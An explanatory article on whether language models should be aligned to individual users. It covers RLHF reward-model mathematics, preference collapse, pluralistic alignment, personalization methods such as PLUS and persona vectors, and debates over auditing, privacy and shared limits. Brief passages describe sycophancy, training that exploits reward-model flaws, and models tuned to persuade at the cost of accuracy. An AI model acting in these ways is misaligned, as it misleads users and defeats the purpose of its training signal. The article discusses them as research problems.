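# Personalized alignment: should AI models align to individual users?

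## What it means to align a model to one user

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, using probabilities it learned from an enormous body of writing. Alignment is further training that makes the model behave as people want, such as by being helpful and civil and refusing to assist with a crime. Companies mostly align a model once for everybody, by pooling many people's judgments and training the model to meet the resulting standard. This is called aggregated alignment. Personalized alignment instead adapts a model's answers to the preferences, values or circumstances of the individual user. Researchers disagree about how far that adaptation should go and who should set its limits.

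Suppose two people ask a chatbot, "Should I quit my job and open a bakery?" One wants a two-sentence verdict, while the other wants to hear about rent, savings and the odds of failure before any advice. Neither is wrong about what makes a good answer, but a model that applies the same standard to everyone has to disappoint one of them.

### How a model learns one standard for everyone

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of its answers and train a second model to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models supply some of the judgments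 that people once did.

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The records of these choices are called preference data. Some raters also score how much better the answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, though training commonly uses only which answer was preferred. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since the rater only judges it against the other one.

A reward model turns these records into scores. Developers typically build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it puts out a single number, r, for a given prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the scores to the raters' choices:

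P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores to predict how often each wins. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 wins about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. An answer's score depends on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged it.

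In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the scores are only a stand-in for what people want, training that pursues them without restraint tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The quantity they maximize is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Lambert derives the best possible solution:

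π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on the preference data without a separate reward model, has the same solution.

### A 60/40 split, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Of the raters who see the bakery question, 60% always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a cautious one. The starting model gives the two answers equally often, and β is 0.1.

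Call the reward gap d = r_blunt − r_cautious. Fitting the reward model means choosing d to maximize

0.6 × ln sigmoid(d) + 0.4 × ln(1 − sigmoid(d)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6 × (1 − sigmoid(d)) = 0.4 × sigmoid(d), so sigmoid(d) = 0.6 and d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. So far, the reward model has reproduced the 60/40 split.

The distortion comes in the next step. Dividing the solution for the blunt answer by the solution for the cautious one cancels Z, along with the two equal starting probabilities, and leaves

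π(blunt) / π(cautious) = e^(0.405/0.1) = (0.6/0.4)^10 ≈ 57.7.

Odds of 57.7 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. A three-fifths majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule that training makes an answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If β is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, an 80/20 split among raters leaves the minority's answer with a probability of about 0.0001%.

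Whether this is a fault depends on why 60% of the choices favored the blunt answer. The gap would also be 0.405 if every rater wavered, picking the blunt answer six times in ten. Sharpening then helps somewhat, as a majority vote does, because it filters out chance. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random. But if each rater has a consistent preference and 40% of them prefer the other answer, those same people lose out every time. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from pooled records that don't identify the raters.

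One remedy is to weaken the sharpening. At β = 1 the formula returns exactly 60/40. Slocum and colleagues get the same effect by splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of answers separately from closeness to the starting model. In their experiments a middle setting worked best, because quality began to fall as variety rose. This approach gives the minority view a proportionate share of the model's answers, which helps anyone who wants a range of views but does much less for one person with a specific question.

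Now train a reward model on the blunt-preferring raters alone. They all agree, so p = 1, and the best fit would need sigmoid(d) = 1. No finite gap reaches that, so d grows until training stops. It does not have to grow far: with a gap of just 1, the odds in favor of the blunt answer are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The cautious group's own reward model gives the same result the other way round. If users split as the raters did, the chance that a user gets the answer they prefer looks like this:

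| Training | Users who prefer blunt | Users who prefer cautious | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| One pooled reward, β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| A separate reward for each group | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Proportional answers satisfy fewer people overall than majority rule does. Without information about who is asking, a model can satisfy at most 60% of people. The only way to satisfy more is to make the reward depend on the user as well as on the question and the answer, as personalized RLHF does.

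Real training is messier than this. One reward model scores answers to a vast range of prompts, no training run reaches the exact optimum, and starting models are seldom neutral. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a starting model that already favors one answer by 99 to 1 can lead RLHF to discard minority opinions altogether, and reports it in experiments on two small models. The starting model's bias matters for personalization too, because a separate reward can't always correct it. If π₀(y) is zero in the formula, no reward of any size brings the answer back.

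### What the model adapts to

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define personalized alignment as "the conditional adaptation of an LLM's outputs to an individual user". An ordinary language model gives each word a probability that depends on the words before it, written p(w_t | w_<t). Under personalized alignment the probability depends on the user as well:

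p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)

where U_i stands for user number i. The definition leaves open how the information gets in. Developers can retrain the model on one person's feedback, or have the system look things up in that person's files. They can also place a user profile, a stored summary of facts and preferences, in the model's input. In that last case U_i is, strictly speaking, just more preceding text, and an ordinary model becomes a personalized one without any change to its weights. Anyone who has typed "be blunt" at the start of a question has done a little of this by hand. Aggregated alignment never meant that all users read the same words, only that one standard governs how the model responds to what they type.

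*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, separates three things that a model might adapt to. Communication style covers the length, formality and technicality of an answer (the paper calls this "preference personalisation"). Knowledge about the user means facts that the model retains and uses, such as the would-be baker's savings or the country whose employment law applies. Values are the ideology or moral outlook behind the advice, such as how to weigh security against independence.

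Adapting to a user's circumstances, values and preferred style raises different problems. When the right answer depends on circumstances, the same answer for everyone will be wrong for some people. Few would object, for example, to a tutor that keeps track of what a student has already learned. Adapting to values is much more contentious because it changes what the model recommends to two people whose circumstances are identical. Adapting style looks harmless by comparison, but a model that leaves out caveats to suit a user's taste may omit a warning the user needed.

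Kirk and colleagues also describe personalized alignment as "adaptive not selective". A user who chooses the ready-made model closest to their community is selecting. The researchers compare this to buying a suit off the rack, which fits well enough if you have an average build, whereas adaptation is like having a tailor cut the suit to you. Selection was already easy in 2023, when the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 140,000 models. The practical difference can be small, since a model built for a small community shares many of the benefits and risks of a model fitted to one person. But users know when they have picked a model, whereas an adaptive system may change its answers based on inferences they never see.

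Those inferences may also be poor evidence of what the user wants. A system can learn from explicit signals, such as ratings and stated preferences, or from implicit ones, such as the way a person phrases prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who keeps asking for direct answers. The student's behavior suggests a preference for being told, but hints would better serve the goal of learning the subject. Kirk and colleagues accordingly do not claim that personalized alignment gives users what they would endorse on reflection. They connect it with sycophancy and echo chambers. A sycophantic model agrees with or praises a user when it should correct or question them, for example by applauding a plan for a bakery that could not cover its rent. In an echo chamber, a person meets mostly views they already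 hold.

### Personalization as one kind of pluralism

Fitting each user separately is only one way to deal with disagreement. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object that RLHF fits an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise, and they define three alternatives.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Both bakery users would get the case for quitting and the case for staying, and perhaps the option of selling at a weekend market first. This approach needs no information about the user, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly chosen range makes weak positions look as strong as the others.

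Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 30% of the group would say "quit", the model says it 30% of the time. This is more useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey than to a person who wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment reduces this kind of pluralism, so they compared models' answers with human survey responses before and after alignment. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, one version of Meta's Llama 2 was 0.37 away from Americans' answers before alignment and 0.53 away after it. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed a worse match after alignment. The models are old, but the direction of the change is consistent with the 60/40 arithmetic.

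A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect a value or perspective it is asked to adopt. In the paper's notation, a model M takes a question x and an attribute a, and its response M(x, a) must be consistent with a. The attribute might be a culture, a school of political thought or a single value, and several can apply at once. Ziems and colleagues classify personalization as steerable pluralism, since it steers the model toward a particular user's values.

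Steerability is a good but imperfect fit for personalization, because it is an ability and personalization is one use of it. A committed socialist might ask a steerable model for the best libertarian reply to her own argument, which is close to the opposite of having the model adopt her views. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad attributes can oversimplify the people they are supposed to represent. A model that has "Catholic" in a user's profile may respond to a stereotype of Catholics instead of to that user.

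The paper supports building models that developers can align to many attributes, but only "within an acceptable range". It gives hate speech as an example of what may fall outside that range, but does not draw the boundary. It also does not decide "exactly to whom or what to align", which leaves open whether models should adapt to the individual user. A model that can reflect a hundred value systems could take its setting from the user, an employer, a school or a government, and it would meet the definition of steerable pluralism equally well in each case.

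## The case for aligning models to individuals, and how it is done

When a model can reflect many value systems, someone still has to choose among them. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), Cristina Gârbacea, a researcher at the University of Chicago, argues that users should make most of that choice. She accepts that some limits must be the same for everyone. Within those limits, she argues, a model should learn what each person wants, because training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist.

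### Who loses when developers pool preferences

Gârbacea mainly objects that pooling hides minority preferences. The 60/40 bakery example showed this for one preference, and she adds that the losses accumulate, since a person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If each of those preferences splits 60/40 and the splits are unrelated, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of users, are in the majority on all three. A model that always follows the majority therefore goes against at least one preference of nearly four users in five.

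Her description of pooled training as a compromise that fits nobody, like a single shoe size, is true only in some cases. The bakery example involved no compromise, since the blunt answer won and 60% of users got exactly what they wanted. A compromise can win when preferences lie along a scale. Suppose 40% of users want a short answer, 40% want a long one and 20% want a medium one. Users who want short or long answers prefer medium to the opposite extreme, and the medium group has no preference between short and long. The medium answer then wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival. By the earlier formula, with β at 0.1 and a neutral starting model, training raises its probability to about 97%, although 80% of users would prefer a different answer.

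The raters are also unrepresentative. According to Gârbacea, a few thousand people, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, set the standard for billions. She cites findings that models' opinions correlate more closely with those of liberal, educated Westerners than with those of other groups, by up to 0.3 points, and that a model asked what a wedding looks like describes a Western one. These are good reasons to recruit different raters, but even a perfectly representative pool would have majorities and minorities, and better sampling would only change who is in the majority without helping the people outside it.

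Gârbacea's most theoretical step uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. The difficulty can arise with only three voters. If one ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B, then two of the three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority rule gives no consistent order.

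RLHF doesn't break down in this way, because the scores that best fit those voters' choices are a three-way tie, and a model that starts out neutral will give each answer a third of the time. Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's conditions don't formally transfer to RLHF, because Arrow dealt with rankings and RLHF fits numerical rewards to probabilities. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) adds that economists have studied full rankings and political scientists have studied the choice of a winner, whereas a language model produces a distribution over responses. Gârbacea still keeps Arrow's idea that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values.

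That weaker claim is plausible, but it is not a reason to prefer personalization to a better way of pooling preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from similar complaints about RLHF and concludes that developers should use the theory of collective decisions to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. Personalization is not neutral either, since a developer still has to choose between giving the student who keeps asking for direct answers what they request and serving the goal of learning.

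Autonomy is a more direct argument for personalization. If two people disagree about how much risk to accept, or how confident they want an adviser to sound, Gârbacea sees no reason for a company's raters to settle the matter for both. *Guardian Angels* (2026), an essay on the writer Gwern's website, goes further, proposing models that emulate a user's values and preferences to amplify that person's abilities. The argument is strongest when users can see and change what the system has recorded about them, because a system that infers their values without telling them only replaces the raters' judgment with a guess.

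As evidence that personalization works, Gârbacea reports gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks such as predicting how many stars a person gave a product, or writing the headline or email subject line that a particular author would have written. Models are scored on how well they match what the person actually did, so the gains show that samples of someone's past behavior make the rest of it easier to predict. They don't show that people want answers in their own style, and they provide very little evidence about values, such as how a would-be baker weighs security against independence.

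### From one default to many settings

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, raised a similar worry from the business side in *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects. He was responding to the Model Spec, a document OpenAI published in May 2024 that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Lambert observed that a search engine returns a list of results, while a chatbot gives one answer by default, so "opinions are reduced to one answer". He thought this might be an unsolvable problem for large models. He wrote that companies that sell access to a shared model and rely on economies of scale could not train one model per user. But he saw an untapped market in personalization and "letting everyone write their own Model Spec".

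He kept this goal in his later writing. In *Character training*, from early 2025, he wrote that companies should be free to choose a default personality, but that in the long term it would be better if everyone expected providers to make other personalities easy to get. He did not propose regulation, though he liked the idea of testing how wide a range of characters and views a model can express. A few months later, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) described ChatGPT's memory features as a step toward "models tuned to individual users". He also called it a structural limitation that the industry was still optimizing a single default model for very different people.

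Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a textbook chapter with text from 2026, explains a technique called persona vectors. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as extraversion, and average the numbers it computes internally while writing. They do the same with prompts that suppress the trait, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a vector, v. Adding α × v to the model's internal numbers at every step strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. One set of weights can then serve many users, each with their own settings, which largely answers Lambert's 2024 objection about cost. The technique does less to personalize opinions, because the settings so far are for personality.

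Companies have also entered the market he described. In May 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal, and paying subscribers on the web got the enhanced features first (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). This change falls well short of letting users write their own specification.

### Vectors and merged models

Personalized RLHF makes the reward depend on the user. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, write the user-dependent version of the Bradley-Terry formula as

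P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

where z represents the user. One person's z can give the blunt answer a higher score while another's gives the cautious answer a higher score. The methods differ mainly in what z is and where it comes from.

In P-RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, z is a vector that the system learns for each user. Training adjusts the vector and the language model together to fit that user's recorded choices. The system then supplies the vector with each new prompt, which shifts the answer. People with similar tastes end up with similar vectors, so feedback from one can improve the answers another gets. VPL, another method from 2024, computes a vector of 512 numbers from a person's past choices, so it can handle people who were not in the training data. In both methods, nobody can read the vectors, so users have no practical way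 to check or correct them.

In *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang and colleagues split preferences into dimensions and trained a separate model for each preference. They then merged the models that matched a user's preferences by averaging the models' weights. If θ₁ holds the weights of a model trained to be concise and θ₂ those of a model trained to write for experts, then 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ gives a model that writes concisely for experts, with no further training. Ten either-or preferences can be combined in 1,024 ways, but 20 trained models are enough to cover them all.

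However, the merged models lost some general quality. *Personalized Soups* reports that ordinary RLHF did best when GPT-4 judged answers on helpfulness alone. Users are also limited to mixing the preferences that developers thought to train.

One objection to methods that store something for each user is that they cost too much. Gârbacea replies that developers can leave the main model unchanged and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each person. One system, S-LoRA, serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. But Fred Sala, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says in the podcast episode *Personalization, Data, and the Chaos of Fine-Tuning* (2026) that even one adapter per user is probably too expensive. He also doubts that writing preferences into prompts will scale, and favors methods that steer a model's internal activity, as persona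 vectors do. Thousands of adapters would be enough for a company's staff, but a chatbot with a billion users would have to store and update a billion of them.

### A written summary of the user

Nam and colleagues replace the vector with a short text. Their method, PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), trains two models together:

1. A summarizer reads a few of the user's past exchanges and writes a summary of the user's preferences, in fewer than 100 words.
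2. A reward model reads the summary along with two answers to a new prompt, and scores both answers.
3. The summarizer earns a reward of ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which rises toward zero as the scores better predict the user's actual choice.
4. The reward model trains on the same choices, and the cycle repeats with new summaries.

Suppose a user likes quick verdicts, but the summarizer writes only that she is interested in small businesses. That doesn't help the reward model predict which answer she will choose, so the gap between the scores might be 0, which gives a prediction of 50% and a reward of −0.69. If the summarizer instead writes that she wants the verdict first, the gap might be 2, which gives a prediction of 88% and a reward of −0.13. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the summarizer to mention how she likes her answers. She can also read the summary, and a company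 could let her edit it.

The researchers first tested PLUS on simulated users. In one dataset, half the users preferred to hear about dogs and half about cats. PLUS predicted 99.8% of their choices, while a single pooled reward model got 44%, which is no better than guessing. A summarizer without this training described one user as preferring "short, factual information" and left out which animal the user liked. PLUS still reached about 94% for users who liked rabbits or birds instead, whereas VPL fell to 45%. In a harder dataset, users cared about different combinations of four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness. PLUS predicted 62% of their choices, compared with 54% for the pooled model and 71% for a reward model given the users' true priorities.

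For real users they turned to PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and about 20 language models. They trained on 1,000 of these people and measured how often each reward model picked the answer the person had actually chosen:

| What the reward model knows | New conversations with known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user (pooled) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
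| A vector (VPL) | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| A written summary (PLUS) | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's own survey ratings | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS scored three points higher than the pooled model for familiar users but three points lower for new ones. The new users would have been better off with the pooled model, which conflicts with Gârbacea's claim that personalization is a Pareto improvement, meaning that minority users gain and nobody else loses. A sensible system might start with the pooled model and depart from it only as evidence about the user builds up.

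Nam and colleagues attribute the weak results for new users to a dataset that is too small for how much its participants differ. Scarce data is a general objection to personalization, because most people never compare two answers and mark the better one. PLUS partly avoids this problem by learning from ordinary conversations. In the simulated tests, leaving out the rejected answers lowered its accuracy by about one point on one dataset and not at all on the other. But methods that share what they learn across users also depend on who is in the data. If everyone in it likes brief answers, a system can't learn from their choices how to serve someone who doesn't. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyzes mathematically when differences among users help an algorithm find the best recommendation for each of them.

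### The 72% win rate

In another test, Nam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer new prompts from 308 PRISM participants, with and without a PLUS summary of the participant. They had kept these participants' data out of training. Answers written with the summary won 72% of the comparisons, which is the figure they feature most prominently. With the newer GPT-4.1, such answers won 69%.

The real participants never saw these answers. A reward model judged them, using survey ratings of how much each participant cared about qualities such as creativity and factuality. As the table shows, a reward model with that information correctly predicts only about 62% of new users' choices. If its mistakes were random, even an answer that every participant preferred would win only 62% of the time. GPT-4o won about 72% of the time with the summaries, so either these pairs were easier to judge than the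 ones in PRISM, or the judge systematically favored something that the summaries encouraged, such as detail or balance. One test would be to give GPT-4o the wrong person's summary. If it still won about 72% of the time, the improvement would have little to do with the individual.

In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 predicted which of two answers real participants had chosen. For new participants, the summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without it. For participants from the training set, on controversial topics, the summary raised accuracy by 21 points for GPT-4o and 3 for GPT-4.1. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the better model gained less, so these results may not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026.

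The summaries are mostly about style. One participant asked whether Jesus is the Son of God. By default, GPT-4o described the Christian belief. When given a summary saying the user liked detailed, balanced answers, it added that Judaism and Islam take a different view. The answer became broader, but it didn't depend on the participant's beliefs.

### A profile in the prompt

GPT-4o needed no retraining, because the summary went into its prompt as a user profile. This is the cheapest way to personalize a model. Users can also write their own profiles, which comes closest to Lambert's idea of a personal Model Spec.

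The quality of the profile matters a lot. Nam and colleagues found that summaries written by GPT-4o led to 59% accuracy on one simulated dataset, while summaries from a much smaller model trained alongside the reward model led to 70%. Pasting in past exchanges without summarizing them did no better than GPT-4o's summaries. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) also trains a model to write profiles. The model is rewarded according to the probability that a strong language model assigns to the user's actual choice after reading the profile. The paper splits each user's history into an earlier and a later part to train the model to update profiles.

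Profiles need updating because preferences change. Lambert says in a 2026 lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, that preferences drift even while people are labeling data, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as risk tolerance, rightly vary with the situation. She thinks this calls for more sophisticated models of preference.

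Her distinction helps, but inconsistency distorts one person's record more than a large pool. Suppose a user's choices match their settled preference three times out of four. With three recorded choices, which is what PLUS had for each PRISM participant, the majority contradicts that preference about 16% of the time. Across thousands of raters, such random errors cancel out. A longer record would help, but it would also include older choices that the user may no longer stand by. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory partly on whether it stays current, for example by treating a party planned for "next Saturday" as past once that day is over. A preference for blunt advice has no date to show when it has expired, and the user may not notice that the profile is outdated.

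Some skeptics think the pooled default is good enough because hundreds of millions of people use it. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have nothing to compare it with, and that a high average can hide a minority whom the model serves badly. This is a fair criticism of satisfaction surveys, but it doesn't establish how much personalization would help. To measure that, researchers would need to have people use both a default and a personalized model without telling them which is which, and report the results separately for people with unusual preferences.

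## The case for shared standards and limits

What a model tells its users can also affect other people, and a blind trial showing that most people preferred a personalized model would not measure those effects. Some critics conclude that models should behave the same way for everyone, while others accept personalization as long as certain behaviors stay fixed.

### What common behavior protects

The first position, which Gârbacea describes fairly but rejects, is that if billions of people each have a model that behaves differently, regulators can't easily audit those models, users can't expect equal treatment, and nobody can hold the company to account for how "the model" behaves.

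The most practical of these concerns is that personalized models are harder to audit. An auditor can check a model for dangerous medical advice by asking it 1,000 questions and reading the answers. If the answers also depend on ten user settings with two options each, there are 1,024 versions to test. An auditor who checks 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears in only one. If 10 million users were spread evenly across the versions, the faulty one would serve nearly 10,000 people. Models that adapt to written user profiles are even harder to audit, because there is no complete list of possible profiles. Kirk and colleagues add that a personalized system keeps changing as it learns, so an audit can go out of date quickly.

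Equal treatment matters most when people rely on an answer to claim something they are owed. Two tenants in the same city who ask whether a landlord can keep their deposit should get the same account of the law, whatever the model has inferred about their education or temperament. Identical answers can be unfair to some people, such as the 40% in the bakery example. But a tenant who gets a less complete answer than her neighbor has no way of noticing.

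When a model behaves the same way for everyone, people can also debate that behavior in public. If everyone gets much the same answer about a tax plan, a journalist who finds it slanted can publish it, readers can check it, and the company has to respond. When a model slants its answers to suit each user, the people who see a given slant are mostly those least likely to object to it.

Gârbacea accepts that personalization could erode shared knowledge, but says pooled models also distort public argument. She cites a finding that nearly 70% more of people's essays stayed neutral on contested questions after they had used language models extensively. The figure doesn't separate the effect of pooled training from other causes, such as company rules on political topics. Still, a default shared by hundreds of millions of people can narrow debate even without personalization.

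The best answer for defenders of common behavior is Overton pluralism, in which the model gives every user the range of reasonable views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to do this without being prompted to. Their reward mainly combines coverage, the share of a reference list of perspectives that the answer matches, and uniqueness, the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct. For example, an answer might give five views when the list has six. If three of the five match different entries on the list, coverage is 3/6, and if two of the five are near-duplicates, uniqueness is 4/5. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.7 on a test of how well its answers reflected the reference views, while the same model scored 27.2 when the researchers simply told it to give several perspectives.

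The method depends heavily on its reference list. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them, and each perspective counts equally no matter how many people hold it. Critics can read the list and dispute an entry, which they can't do with other people's private profiles. But the method doesn't help a user who wants a recommendation. The would-be baker who asked for a two-sentence verdict would get at least five perspectives and a summary.

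### What a model can do with knowledge of its user

Supporters of the second position start from the risks of personalization and try to contain them. In Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy, many risks come from the same features as the benefits. People can more easily come to depend on a more useful model, and they tend to disclose more to a more empathetic one. The researchers don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, because both depend on how companies build the systems and how people use them.

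Dependency is a risk partly because of business incentives. Companies that earn money from the time people spend with their products, as social media companies do, benefit when people find it hard to stop. Profiling arises when a system has little information about a user and fills the gaps from similar users or demographic guesses. Kirk and colleagues describe a system that treated "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker values benevolence. Such guesses are more likely when a system learns from behavior than when users state their preferences, but stating preferences is unpaid work for the company, and the users whom the defaults serve worst have to do the most of it.

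Even an accurate profile can put privacy at risk. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, published in 2026, analyzes 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system created 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information about the user. Since 84% were directly grounded in what users had said, the system's choice of what to keep was a bigger problem than fabrication. Eighty people who agreed to share their data may not be typical, but the result weakens any defense of personalization that assumes users write their own profiles.

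Personalized models can be used maliciously by their users or against them, and the two call for different limits. A user might adapt a model to mass-produce misogynistic comments, or a fraudster or advertiser might exploit what the system knows about a user. Limiting what users may request doesn't prevent the second kind of misuse.

The second form rests on the fear that personal data make a model much more persuasive. The largest test so far gives that fear only modest support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to shifted opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training models to persuade raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it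 by up to 27%. Both the training and the prompting also tended to make the models less accurate. A shared rule on accuracy would therefore address more of the problem than a ban on profiles. However, the experiments tested political conversations with strangers. They did not test scams or a year of conversations with a model that remembers the user.

### Three tiers and three classes

Kirk and colleagues sort limits into three tiers by who sets them. The first tier is a fixed set of restrictions on content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence, and the company that supplies the model must enforce them. In the second tier, that company or the maker of an application adds its own restrictions, such as a ban on hate speech, or requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. In the third, users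 decide everything else. A lower tier can't override a higher one, so if the supplier rules out bomb-making advice, neither an application nor a user can allow it.

Gârbacea sorts by the kind of behavior instead. Style, tone, length and level of expertise are free to vary. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable users need safeguards, including openness about what the system is doing, user control, and active measures against reinforcing harmful patterns. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms others stay the same for everyone. The two schemes usually agree, but not always, as these invented requests show:

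| Request | Who decides, under the tiers of Kirk and colleagues | Class, under the scheme of Gârbacea |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep your answers short." | The user | Free to vary |
| "Judge my career plans by my religious values." | The user, unless the company has a rule | Needs safeguards |
| "Treat this false claim about vaccines as true." | The company, if the claim is legal | Same for everyone |
| "Help me write a violent threat." | The law | Same for everyone |

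The vaccine request shows the main difference. Under the tiers, a company could let users choose false statements because these are often legal, but Gârbacea would not allow this.

She argues that behaviors affecting other people should be universal, while those that mainly affect the user can vary. This distinction works well for fraud and for font size. It works less well for her own rule against content that could harm the user, because that harm may affect no one else. Protecting people from their own choices needs a separate argument, which she doesn't supply. The distinction also doesn't settle much about values. How the would-be baker weighs security against independence is her own business if she has no children to support, but if she does, the same advice affects them too.

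### OpenAI's rule

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* limits personalization with a commitment that it "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level." OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Guidelines are defaults that a profile may change, but nobody can override a root-level rule in any conversation.

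OpenAI's root rules protect users themselves as well as other people. In October 2025 OpenAI added one that discourages behavior likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, including when they treat it as a companion. Because it is a root rule, a lonely user can't remove it through personalization, even though the user is the person most at risk. OpenAI also has separate principles for teenagers, so its shared standards don't treat everyone identically.

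OpenAI organized the newest version of its Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those limits. A new subsection covers how the model should use memories to understand what a person wants. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. That moves the document toward Gârbacea's scheme, though the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found it much like its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

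These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2025 commitment on personalization covers only OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, though the company encourages outside developers to follow it.

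### Does personal training weaken safety?

A personalized model might break shared limits even if no user asks it to, because training it to please one person could damage its judgment about safety. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, which compares eight methods for predicting people's preferences.

The study used three datasets. P-SOUPS, from the *Personalized Soups* project, contains simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for users. The third contains five real people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Personalization helped most where users disagreed most. The best method on P-SOUPS, the P-RLHF reward model, predicted 86% of choices, while the pooled model did no better than guessing. On the Reddit summaries, where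 people mostly agreed, the gains were small.

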